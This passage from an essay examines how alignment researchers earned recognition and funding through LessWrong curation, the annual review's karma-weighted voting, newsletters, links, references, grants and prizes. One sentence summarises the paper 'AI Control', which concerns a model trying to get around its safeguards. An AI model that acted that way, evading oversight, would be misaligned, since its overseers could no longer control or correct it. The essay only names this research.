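LessWrong's moderators curated a few posts every week, and once a year the site's users voted on the best posts from the previous year. The Alignment Forum's administrators picked a short reading list for newcomers. From 2018 to 2022 one researcher, Rohin Shah, selected alignment work for a newsletter. An author could reasonably mention being chosen in any of these ways to a funder, but the people choosing had different aims, and most weren't trying to certify alignment research.

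### Weekly curation

According to LessWrong's FAQ, the moderators curated about three posts a week that seemed to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". A clear explanation of an old idea could meet this standard as easily as a new result. The moderators chose only from Frontpage posts, which they had already judged relevant to the site's main interests, of lasting value, and written to explain rather than persuade. Organisational announcements and news therefore almost never qualified.

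A curated post got a star beside its title and a place on the home page, which showed the three most recent choices. The moderators also emailed it to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers by January 2025, far more than the forum's 50 to 100 members. Typically, more than half of the subscribers opened the email.

In 2018 the effect seems to have been smaller. The moderators curated an issue of Shah's newsletter that August, and the newsletter gained 29 subscribers between one issue and the next. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, credited the increase to the curation and to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Shortly before, a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had brought in 112 subscribers.

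The moderators often posted a comment explaining their choice. For example, a LessWrong team member curated a post on the basic problems with prediction markets because they thought it was valuable to explore the topic critically, and pointed readers to the debate in its comments. The same person curated another post partly because simple explanations of notable concepts were among their favourite kinds of post. These comments openly reflect one moderator's taste, and don't suggest that anybody had checked the work in detail.

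Most curated posts also had little to do with alignment. LessWrong ran a podcast of curated posts, and its seven episodes between 24 July and 26 August 2022 included advice on surveys, an essay on grieving and a post about the mountaineer Toni Kurz. One episode was plainly about alignment. Another was by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, but it was an essay about slack and hobbies. A funder who read "curated on LessWrong" in an application needed to check what the post was about.

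### The introductory sequences

A sequence is an ordered set of posts. The AI Alignment Forum recommended four of them to anyone new to the field:

- *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, asks how an agent can reason about a world that it is itself part of.
- *Iterated Amplification*, by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, proposes building a powerful system in steps, with people using today's AI assistants to help train the next ones.
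- *Value Learning*, by Shah, examines whether an AI system could learn what people want, for instance from how they behave.
- *AGI Safety from First Principles*, by Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind, sets out the general argument that AI systems more capable than humans could be dangerous.

The administrators described these sequences, fairly, as covering several paradigms, but a newcomer would naturally also conclude that these five people had defined the field. At least three of them, Garrabrant, Demski and Shah, could promote other people's posts to the forum. Someone who learned to write about the problems in these sequences was therefore also learning what some of the forum's gatekeepers cared about.

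Voters seem to have agreed with at least part of the reading list. The FAQ named *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of Garrabrant and Demski's sequence, among the forum's top-voted posts, along with Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The reading list must have brought *Embedded Agents* extra readers, but most newcomers couldn't vote on the forum, so its score there probably reflected members' opinions.

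One reader who discovered the FAQ in late 2021 took its advice very literally. They started with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list, and found it a confusing introduction, though they later appreciated it. They also didn't realise at first there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. They suggested adding AGI Safety Fundamentals (a course of readings) and MLAB (a machine learning course).

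Another reader pointed out that Christiano's work had moved far beyond iterated amplification, so the list could mislead people even about the researchers on it. A newcomer might spend months on a problem that its best-known proponent was no longer focusing on, only to find that nobody was excited by the result. The same four sequences were still on the list in 2026.

### One researcher's newsletter

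Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry puts the number at over 2,600 by May 2022. The latest listed episode of the audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, covers issue 173 and is dated 21 July 2022, so the newsletter seems to have stopped around then.

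Shah looked for papers and posts in other newsletters, on blogs and Twitter, and through a site for sorting new academic papers. He summarised the ones he chose, usually added his own opinion, and put everything in a public spreadsheet. Each issue took him about 15 hours. He thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because people who write up an idea usually believe it is important, and a researcher who didn't do the work can put it in perspective.

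Most of the field was likely to hear about a paper that Shah included in the newsletter. In 2019 he believed that nearly everyone in AI safety read it, and estimated that they could account for only 100 to 200 of the subscribers. To find out who the others were, he looked up 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in catastrophic risk from AI, four belonged to the community that worried about it, three were students, and five he couldn't easily find. The newsletter therefore also brought work to people who might never have visited the forum.

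Inclusion in the newsletter was still a poor guide to quality, as Shah himself said. In 2019 he admitted that he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents that MIRI favoured, because he found it hard to understand. Two years later his views had settled and he had become more selective. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah (2021) wrote that he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably choose quite different ones.

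He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He was often wrong about how important something was, even by his own standards, and when a paper didn't impress him, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. This favored people who could talk with him. He also chose things that other researchers would benefit from knowing, and a small improvement in learning from human feedback might be very valuable to the world but not worth an alignment researcher's time to read about.

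Shah worried a little that his readers might all come to believe something because it was in the newsletter, and then become too confident because everyone around them believed it too. He thought this was unlikely for most ideas, since each issue contained so many. But it could also happen with reputations. If three researchers recommend an applicant's paper and know it only from Shah's summary, the funder has only one independent opinion.

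### How the annual review worked

The annual review was slower and more elaborate than curation. LessWrong described it as "kind of like our site's peer review process", and its purpose was to reassess posts after the initial hype had faded and their flaws had had time to show. It usually ran over December and January and covered posts from the previous calendar year. The most recent review, of posts from 2024, began in December 2025. On the usual schedule, the review of posts from 2025 would begin in December 2026.

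The announcement of the 2024 review, *Are we full of bullshit?*, describes three phases. In the first, users nominated posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needed two positive votes to advance. The team had introduced this phase because the number of posts had grown from about 1,500 in the first review to 4,250 for 2021, far too many to discuss individually.

In the second phase, which lasted a month, people wrote reviews, which were comments assessing a post in hindsight. The organisers asked reviewers to be specific. A reviewer who said they had sent a post to seven people, and explained what it helped them understand, gave voters much more information than one who only called it great. Authors could also review their own posts, and two self-reviews by a DeepMind researcher won prizes in the review of 2022's posts.

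Only posts with at least one review were supposed to reach the final vote, which was the third phase. The voting page made people at least skim a post's reviews before settling on their vote.

Voters chose a strength for each vote, and a vote of strength *n* used *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points, so a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. Each voter had 500 points, enough for eleven 9s or fifty 4s. If someone went over 500, the software scaled all their votes down. One user thought 500 was far too many, because only very active readers would have opinions on enough posts to use them all. This user expected to raise some 1s to 4s and some 4s to 9s just to use up the points, but thought most people wouldn't bother.

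The rules also discouraged criticism of obscure posts. A post needed one review to reach the final vote, and a critic who wrote its first review would meet that requirement. The critic could wait for someone else to review the post favourably first, but would have to keep checking back. A reader suggested letting people mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards the requirement.

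Another change probably helped well-known authors. In the first review, the team hid authors' names and put the posts in random order. Raemon (2024) wrote in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* that the team had mostly moved away from this, and was unsure whether hiding the names was worth it.

### Karma in the review vote

In the first review, only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted. The team later opened the vote to others, but gave users above the 1,000-karma threshold three times the weight of those below it.

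For the review of 2023's posts, the organisers replaced the old karma threshold with a gradual scale and multiplied each person's votes by the strength of their strong vote. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that the threshold had given too much power to people with 1,000 karma and too little to people who had been around much longer and shown good judgement. The organisers kept the new scale for 2024.

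| Voter's karma | Weight before the change | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 13 |

Under the new rule, a vote of strength 9 from a complete newcomer added 9 to a post's total, and the same vote from someone with 10,000 karma added 81. Users with 500 and 1,000 karma now had nearly equal influence, but someone with 100,000 karma had more than twice as much as someone with 1,000.

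The review was therefore not independent of karma. The people whose votes counted most when a post came out also had the most voting weight in the review, although they had a year to change their minds. The weights also appear to have come from general LessWrong karma, with no extra weight for Alignment Forum members, so a popular essayist on psychology could have had more influence over the ranking of an alignment paper than most people who worked on alignment.

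### From thousands of posts to fifty

The two most recent reviews had similar numbers at most stages:

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| With a review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |
| People who cast at least six votes | 161 | 135 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |

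About 1 per cent of the posts from 2024 were among the final 50. Of the others, 4,155 dropped out because they were never nominated, and most of those were probably posts that few people had read or that nobody remembered a year later. A post with a review and a positive total had about a one in four chance of selection, so the hard part for an unknown author was getting noticed.

Few people examined the posts that got through. Of the 363 voters in the 2024 review, 228 voted on five posts or fewer. The organisers extended the discussion phase because they thought the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation, and they particularly wanted critical reviews. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* gave the ranking so far with reviewers' names, and most of the top 15 appear to have had no reviewer yet. A high rank at that stage mostly meant that voters remembered the post fondly.

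### What the voters chose

LessWrong's moderators treated the vote as a strong indicator of what to include in the published selection, but reserved the right to make editorial judgements. In earlier years, when they printed the winners as books, they had worked down the ranking until they ran out of room, skipping posts that didn't suit the format, such as a very long annual review of AI charities.

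In February 2024 the team gave the winners a permanent page. *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) described how the team sorted the top 50 posts of each year into six "books", two of which were AI Strategy and Technical AI Safety. These categories are useful to a funder because the ranking itself mixed all topics together. In the 2023 results, for example, *Guide to rationalist interior decorating* came directly below *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

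Posts about alignment still did well. The top six posts in the nomination vote for 2022 were all about AI, according to *The LessWrong 2022 Review Review Phase*. Four were by either Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, or Christiano. For 2024, LessWrong displayed short descriptions of 49 selected posts. About 22 of these concern alignment or the risks of advanced AI, or about 17 without the more philosophical essays and those that mention AI only as one example.

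The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place with one of those essays and had six posts in the top 50, all from a series on how beings with different values should treat each other. Readers evidently found the series valuable, but its success is little evidence of whether he could run an experiment or check a proof. The top 50 also included a post on a method for confining what a neural network learns to particular parts of the network, which is much closer to the work a technical employer would hire for.

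A funder could learn more from the reviews than from the ranking, because reviewers gave their names and reasons. The top post from 2023 was *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, on preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to get around the safeguards. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote a review arguing against this line of research. The site showed a one-line version of his objection alongside the post, as it did for any review with at least 10 karma. A funder considering somebody who worked on AI control could read the post and the review to understand the disagreement.

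## What did it mean to be cited or answered by an established researcher?

An applicant who told a funder that a well-known researcher had noticed their work could mean that the researcher had linked to one of their posts, written a serious reply to it, recommended them in public, or vouched for them privately. These acts required very different levels of commitment from the researcher, and a funder who treated them alike could badly misjudge the applicant.

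### What each kind of attention costs

A link takes a few seconds to add. It shows that the researcher knew about the post and thought it relevant to what they were writing, perhaps as an example of a mistake.

A substantive reply from an established researcher shows interest more reliably than approval. Writing one takes anything from ten minutes to several days. Busy people rarely spend that long on something they consider worthless, but they may well do so on something they consider wrong and influential. Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in response to a post by Yudkowsky, and a good part of it explains what he rejected. A funder can at least read the reply to find out whether the researcher approved.

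A public recommendation may take less time than a reply, but it puts the researcher's reputation at risk. If a researcher calls an unknown person one of the most promising newcomers in the field and that person then produces three years of muddled work, anyone who saw the recommendation can hold it against the researcher.

A researcher who gives a private reference risks their reputation with only one listener, but that listener may ask them for another reference later. They can also be franker than in public. Employers want to know if an applicant works hard but needs close supervision, and hardly anybody writes that under a forum post. The drawbacks are for the applicant, who can't see the reference or correct a mistake in it, and can't get one at all without knowing an established researcher.

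A signal is useful to a funder if the researcher would rarely give it to somebody weak. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 applicants would do good work. If an established researcher has linked to posts by 10 of the good applicants and 20 of the weak ones, an applicant with a link has a one in three chance of being good, up from one in five. If the same researcher would privately give a glowing reference to 8 of the good applicants and 2 of the weak ones, an applicant with that reference has a four in five chance. An applicant without it still has a chance of 12 in 90, or about 13 per cent, so lacking the reference lowers an applicant's chance much less than having it raises it.

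### Counting links

Links are the only one of the four acts that anyone has counted on a large scale. LessWrong records a "pingback" when one post links to another. In December 2023, during the annual review, a member of the site's team queried the database to find which posts from 2022 had attracted the most, hoping to turn up hidden gems. *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count* lists the top 100, in order of the combined karma of whatever linked to them. Some of them show how far links and karma could diverge:

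| Post from 2022 | Karma | Pingbacks |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* | 870 | 158 |
| *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | 862 | 27 |
| *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* | 647 | 16 |
| *Simulators* | 612 | 127 |
| *It's Probably Not Lithium* | 441 | 5 |
| *How likely is deceptive alignment?* | 101 | 47 |
| Chapter 3 of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI | 79 | 36 |

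*AGI Ruin* is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano's response to it got almost the same karma but about a sixth as many links. The essay on containment strategy ranked third in the table by karma but roughly 52nd by links, while Byrnes's chapter ranked 78th by karma and 13th by links.

Among the 100 posts in the table, those with more karma tended to attract more links (pingbacks), but there were plenty of exceptions. The rank correlation between karma and pingbacks is 0.47, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. (The squared differences between each post's two ranks add up to about 87,800, and 1 − 6 × 87,800 / (100 × 9,999) is 0.47.)

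That figure doesn't describe LessWrong as a whole, because the table leaves out nearly everything written that year. Adding the missing posts that had high karma (500, for example) but no links would lower the correlation, while adding the many that had hardly any votes and no links would raise it. The second group is probably far larger, so the correlation across all posts may well be higher.

The other distortion is self-citation. Byrnes pointed out in the comments on *2022 and all time posts by pingback count* that the list would look pretty different without self-citations, and that his own posts would probably all disappear. The list's compiler thought the totals were still fairly legitimate, because successful follow-up work by the same author is some evidence that the original post was valuable. This is reasonable for finding valuable posts that have been overlooked, but less helpful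 to a funder who wants to know whether anybody else used the work.

A later version of the count separated out authors' links to their own posts, and Byrnes seems to have been right. Twelve chapters of his series appeared near the top of that version with 247 links in total, but only 56 came from other people. Chapter 3 had 37 links, 9 of them from other people. This is to be expected, since the chapters of a long series naturally refer to one another. A more extreme example is David Gross's *Notes on Resolve*, which had 9 karma and 28 links, all of them his own. By contrast, 157 of the 159 links to *AGI Ruin* by then came from other people.

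Removing self-links also strengthens the correlation between links and karma. Across 99 of the most-linked posts in the later version, the rank correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.73. Part of the increase is an artefact, because at least fifteen of those posts made the list only because of their authors' own links, and most of them also had little karma. Even so, karma and links from other people seem to have been fairly well correlated. One likely reason is that a post with more readers gets more of both, so a funder who treats an applicant's karma and links as separate evidence is partly counting the same readers twice.

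Writers without conventional credentials could attract links. *Simulators*, on how to understand what language models do, appeared under the pseudonym "janus", and 123 of its 128 links in the later version came from other people. Readers can't tell from the count whether any of those came from an established researcher. One reader suggested ranking posts with a version of PageRank, which Habryka had already tried for votes. That would come closer to measuring attention from leading researchers, but it still wouldn't distinguish links that agree with a post from links that disagree with it.

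### References and membership

References could determine whether an applicant became a member. In 2021 an administrator told the doctoral student who had applied three times that, in the team's judgment, they did not yet meet the bar. The administrator called the survey of interpretability research that the student had written with a member "great", but said the student would probably need additional highly relevant papers or "really great references" to get in.

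References could therefore make up for a lack of papers, which helped people working on problems that were unwelcome at conferences. But the references had to come from the right people. The student's co-author, who was already a member, had contacted a moderator more than once on the student's behalf, and this had not been enough.

The administrator also admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. Researchers in that area could publish in ordinary computer science venues more easily than people working on agent foundations, so the administrators missed a lot of their work. The administrator had recently come to see interpretability as more important, and said they might later feel "really silly" about the decision.

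Asking for references can correct a blind spot like this if the administrators ask somebody who knows the neglected area. If they ask the people they already talk to, they may get several sincere opinions from researchers who haven't read the relevant work either. The student would then lose out for the same reason as before, but the decision would look better supported.

### Paul Christiano and Forrest Landry

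A well-documented dispute over a senior researcher's reply involved Forrest Landry, who was little known in AI safety. He argued that controlling artificial general intelligence well enough to keep it safe was impossible in principle. Remmelt Ellen, who helped run AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for small research teams, read one of his drafts and spent months questioning him about it. In an early three-hour call, some of Landry's answers struck Ellen as word salad. Ellen later found the arguments sensible and wrote seven summaries, but even patient readers needed one-to-one explanations to follow them.

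Ellen had suggested that the community's blind spots were keeping it from taking outsiders like Landry seriously. Christiano read some of the writing and disagreed, commenting that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He added that he had read it only lightly, that the scientific community might have a blind spot of its own, and that the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

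The comment resurfaced in January 2024, after the organisers of AI Safety Camp appealed for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied that he saw a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had declined for a good reason. In the copy of the post on another site, one of his doubts was that Ellen kept sharing Landry's writing. Kwa was 90 per cent sure the writing was crankery, and quoted Christiano to show that he wasn't alone in thinking so.

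Christiano had written a quick reply with several qualifications. Kwa quoted only the harshest sentence, which then served as a public warning about a programme whose teams worked in many different areas. It is unclear how much harm this did, because the camp was short of money before Kwa wrote, and other people in the discussion who had reservations about Ellen had formed their own opinions of him.

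Ellen thought Christiano had seized on one statement of the conclusion, misinterpreted it, and dismissed the whole project. Ellen considered it unhealthy for insiders to spread quick, confident judgements of outsiders' work, especially when the reasoning was unfamiliar and took time to follow. New scientific paradigms, he said, had often come from unexpected places and looked incomprehensible to insiders. He also asked what a reader who was 95 per cent sure an argument was unsound should do about the other 5 per cent, given how much would change if alignment turned out to be impossible.

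Kwa conceded that relying on prestige had flaws, but said the alternative was his own judgement, which might be biased. In a later discussion, a critic of Landry's defended Christiano more directly. Landry's reasoning drew on his own 517-page book of metaphysics, which used words such as "proof" and "theorem" in unusual senses. The critic had looked through a shorter version and about 50 pages of Landry's articles, and thought it unreasonable to expect Christiano to finish the book before expressing an opinion. The critic argued that anyone who claims to have established a scientific fact has to communicate it in a clear and standard way. Ellen had already partly accepted this, and now wrote "formal reasoning" instead of "proof".

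Ellen's question about the other 5 per cent deserves an answer, because six hours is not long to spend on an argument that might overturn a field. If 20 outsiders each had a 5 per cent chance of being right, and each argument took six hours to assess, a researcher could expect to find one correct argument in 120 hours. That is about three weeks of full-time work, and it would be an excellent use of the time. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, it would take 6,000 hours, or about three years. People who say they are 95 per cent sure have rarely thought hard about which of these figures is closer, and nobody can find out unless somebody does some of the reading.

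Anders Sandberg, who was well known for his work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, spent six hours discussing the argument and then began working with Landry on a mathematical model of part of it. Ellen asked why Sandberg would do this if Landry were a crank. The critic replied that they did not expect a joint paper by the two men to be crankery, but did expect its premises to be too strong for it to be very informative about AI.

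The critic had read the research proposal, so Sandberg's name may not have been the only reason for this more favourable view. But the collaboration seems to have given Landry some standing that Ellen's own explanations had not. Ellen objected to judging an argument by an insider's authority, yet used Sandberg's involvement in much the same way. That is understandable, because when readers won't work through an argument, its author can offer them little better evidence than the name of someone who has.

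### The cost of vetting strangers

Hiring someone unknown involves the same problem. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team called Dovetail, described it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. He could just message an acquaintance, but when "a random person" applied, his reaction was "now I have to vet you".

This is a good reason to rely on other people's judgement, and a stronger one as the field grows. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had increased roughly twentyfold in three years. If a team of three receives 300 applications and spends two hours reading each applicant's work, that takes 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks for one person. Asking a trusted colleague about the 30 applicants they know might take an afternoon, so the team might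 understandably start there.

But the colleague knows only 30 of the 300 people. The other 270 may include better researchers, who will stay unknown if every small team relies on acquaintances to save resources. Altair's point about these savings gives no reason to think that acquaintances do better work.

The case for deferring to experts about ideas is similar. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) accepted that people could reasonably give weight to the views of people they respected, especially if they did not yet know much about AI. But he thought many gave too much weight to the views of Yudkowsky, whose forecasting record he considered mixed at best. Garfinkel's examples included Yudkowsky's early expectation that his own team could build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how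 much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

One commenter argued that a person can be an unusually innovative thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight, a distinction the debate had tended to blur. On this view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas and arguments to take seriously, because there are too many for anyone to examine them all. The same distinction applies to references. An established researcher is well placed to recommend someone's work, and a funder can act on that by reading it, but it is much riskier for the funder to take on trust that the person is right.

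Deference also becomes more dangerous when everybody defers to the same people. Attention on LessWrong was quite concentrated. Four people (Byrnes, John Wentworth, Nate Soares and Alex Turner) wrote 33 of the 99 heavily linked posts from 2022, although many of the links to Byrnes's posts were his own. Transformer argued that researchers and funders who lived and worked in the same few places could mistake groupthink for truth. It cited Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Whether or not he is right, a newcomer who enters an area because a few leading people are excited about it is vulnerable, since the leaders' praise may be worth much less if they change their minds.

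As with Shah's newsletter, a funder can mistake one opinion for several. In the earlier example, one in five applicants is good. Suppose that established researchers are four times as likely to recommend a good applicant as a weak one. One recommendation then raises the chance that an applicant is good from 20 to 50 per cent. A second, independent recommendation raises it to 80 per cent, and a third to about 94 per cent. If the second and third people are only repeating what they heard from the first, the chance is still 50 per cent rather than 94. All three may be sincere and sound equally confident, so the funder needs to ask each of them what they have read of the applicant's work and whether they had an opinion of it before they heard anybody else's.

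## Did a good forum record lead to grants, jobs and mentors?

A good record on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum helped some people get grants, although the funders who said so nearly always had other reasons too. The best evidence comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which funded individuals and small organisations working on threats to humanity's future, and whose managers published their reasons for making grants. In 2019, Habryka, who also ran LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, wrote many of the most detailed explanations. He tried to give his real reasons even when others would have been easier to defend.

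### Grants that cited online writing

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) covers 21 grants worth $875,150, and the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) covers another 13 worth $415,697. Habryka counted online writing in favour of at least five of the recipients:

| Recipient | Grant | Online writing | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Textbook reviews on LessWrong, clear write-ups of his ideas | Endorsements from researchers Habryka trusted |
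| Jacob L. | $27,000 | Essays on LessWrong | Helped run a conference, had backing from two other institutions |
| David Manheim | $30,000 | Comments and blog posts | Doctorate, work with established research teams, success as a forecaster |
| Joar Skalse | $10,000 | Further thoughts on alignment | Co-author of an important paper |
| Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | $20,000 | Frequent LessWrong and blog posts | Fiction that Habryka's contacts admired, good work in operations |

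None of these five explanations mentions a karma total or Alignment Forum membership. Habryka had read at least some of what these people wrote, so he had little need for a score. Ozzie Gooen, who received $70,000 to build forecasting software, did use LessWrong votes in his application as one of his short-term measures of success. Habryka praised him for writing up his thinking in public but did not mention how many votes it got.

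Public writing seems to have mattered most for Manheim, who wanted to study how companies and states would behave as AI advanced. Habryka was sceptical of academic work on international relations and not excited about the project, but he trusted Manheim's judgement. Without Manheim's record of public discussion, he wrote, "I likely wouldn't be recommending this grant". He would also hesitate to fund Manheim again if Manheim stopped taking part in public discussion.

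This is close to an ordinary credential, because Habryka relied on the record in a field he felt unable to judge well. But Manheim also had a doctorate from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and had turned a very terse post by Scott Garrabrant into a joint paper. Someone with only the comments and blog posts would have been a much weaker candidate.

Skalse, still an undergraduate, had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Habryka considered probably the second most important piece of alignment writing of the previous year, after *Embedded Agency*. Most of its authors had little research experience. They had also published it as a series of blog posts, which Habryka thought made it much more accessible, so the forum helped Skalse mainly by bringing readers to a good paper.

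A lack of attention could also count against people. When AI Safety Camp received $41,000 in August 2019, Habryka worried that no alignment researcher seemed to have commented on its participants' work. He acknowledged that much of it was in formats that were slow to read, such as code repositories. He approved the grant but said he would not fund another camp without investigating it much more thoroughly.

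By 2021 a fund manager could cite posts on the Alignment Forum itself when explaining a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (2021) supported Adam Shimi for a year of independent research, and the manager who explained the decision particularly liked one of his literature reviews. Shimi had also finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had been working with Evan Hubinger of MIRI since the middle of that year. Hubinger helped manage the fund during that round but did not vote on Shimi's application.

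### Grants to people the managers knew

Many of the fund's early grants to individual researchers went to people without a public record. Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. He thought their research directions were promising, and for each man he added, "I personally learn a lot about AI safety every time I talk with him". He had co-founded a company with Srinivasan. MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the three men's work later.

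Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house. He admitted that he had seen no concrete, externally verifiable evidence that clearly showed Flexman's competence, but he had a good impression of Flexman and a strong recommendation from a collaborator. Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who was living with him at the time. Lynn also had a conventional credential, a gold medal in the Latvian mathematics olympiad. Habryka considered success in such competitions one of the best predictors of progress on the core problems of AI safety.

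In August 2019, Zhu recommended two more researchers without mentioning any online writing. Alexander Siegenfeld ($20,000) was a friend from university whom a MIRI researcher had also endorsed. MIRI had offered Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ($30,000) an internship. These seven grants totaled $183,000, compared with $117,000 for the five in the table.

Habryka explained the advantage of being known when he recommended $30,000 for Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts. He liked the little of her research he had read, but said this was not why he recommended the grant. He noted that she had been part of the community for several years, and that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand it and show that they could be trusted. A forum record might shorten that time, but only if funders read the forum.

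In the discussion *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one reader of both grant rounds was puzzled that most of the AI safety grantees had almost no online presence. The reader knew of only two exceptions, Turner and Manheim. The people this reader would have been most excited to fund were those who wrote interesting things about AI safety on LessWrong, and the reader named five, including John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes and Hubinger.

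A fund manager replied that active online contributors were usually exciting applicants, but relatively few had applied. Zhu had found some of the grantees by networking among people interested in alignment. Another commenter thought that people met at private research retreats or on visits to MIRI were, on average, better than those who posted on LessWrong, and expected Habryka to be biased towards LessWrong users when candidates were otherwise equal.

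That suspicion is reasonable. Ben Pace, who worked on both forums, also helped draft Habryka's explanations in 2019, so the published evidence that funders valued forum writing comes largely from people who had built the forums. It shows that forum writing could lead to funding, but it is much weaker evidence of how a funder with no connection to LessWrong would have seen it.

The fund soon began to rely less on its managers' general judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) reports that it had recruited Adam Gleave, a doctoral student working on technical safety at Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts who also wrote for Shah's newsletter, to evaluate such grants more carefully. Managers like these probably improved the chances of applicants with good but obscure research, and may have reduced the chances of those with a pleasant manner and a thin record.

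### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize paid people more directly for public writing. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it from late 2017 to January 2019. Paul Christiano helped announce the first results and paid for the later rounds. Anyone could enter technical, philosophical or strategic work on alignment by posting it publicly, and a blog post counted as much as a paper.

| Period for entries | Entries | Prizes | Paid out | Average per entry |
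|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The AI Alignment Prize totaled $60,000. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds also add up to $60,000.

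Most of the winners whose affiliations the organisers listed already had a position in the field. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) listed six winners. Four came from MIRI or the Foundational Research Institute, another nonprofit, and John Maxwell and Alex Mennen had no affiliation. The second-round results on LessWrong listed one more unaffiliated winner, Alex Zhu, who came fifth. MIRI counted three of that round's other winners as its staff or associates. Unaffiliated people therefore won three of the first eleven prizes and $5,000 of the first $30,000.

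Even they were not necessarily strangers. Mennen recalled thinking of one of his winning ideas at AI Summer Fellows 2017, months before the prize existed. Zhu is presumably the Alex Zhu who was recommending grants for the Long-Term Future Fund a year later. If so, he went from winning $1,000 for blog posts to helping distribute hundreds of thousands of dollars. But he had also co-founded a software company and seems to have known many people in the field, so winning fifth prize was probably not the main reason he got the role.

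The prize persuaded some established people to write. Garrabrant, who won the first round with a classification of the ways a proxy for a goal can fail, said he had left the post about 20 per cent written for months and probably would not have finished it without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI won prizes in three rounds. In the third, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), she received $7,500 for an essay explaining her research agenda. She later said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. The Long-Term Future Fund went on to give her $100,000 for research based on that agenda.

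The prize had a more mixed effect on newcomers. After the first results, one reader started putting real effort into alignment because the prize suggested that serious researchers wanted contributions from amateurs. By the end, others had given up. A commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019), *Announcement*, guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and then become discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. Another said they had stopped bothering because most winners were people with some prestige who would have done the work anyway.

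The figures support the idea that the amount of money was not the main problem. The number of entries kept falling even though the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold between the first round and the last, when four in ten entries won something. One reader who worked on LessWrong had expected to need about a month to produce anything that could win. A month's work for a small chance at $5,000 is poor pay, so most entrants had other reasons to enter.

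Christiano defended paying people for work they would have done anyway, because he wanted good alignment research to reliably bring in money. If the judges had rewarded only work that the prize had caused, every winner would have had to make it look as if they would not otherwise have done it. That is a good argument for a prize as a source of income, but this one seems to have found unknown researchers only occasionally. One of its organisers concluded from the discussion that subsidising study and mentoring would be better, since beginners needed gradual rewards.

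Later contests had similar ambiguities. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, paid eight people a total of $70,000 in a contest about getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. One winner, Jacob Hilton, now runs ARC, but he was already a professional researcher when he entered, having worked at OpenAI since 2018.

### Three careers

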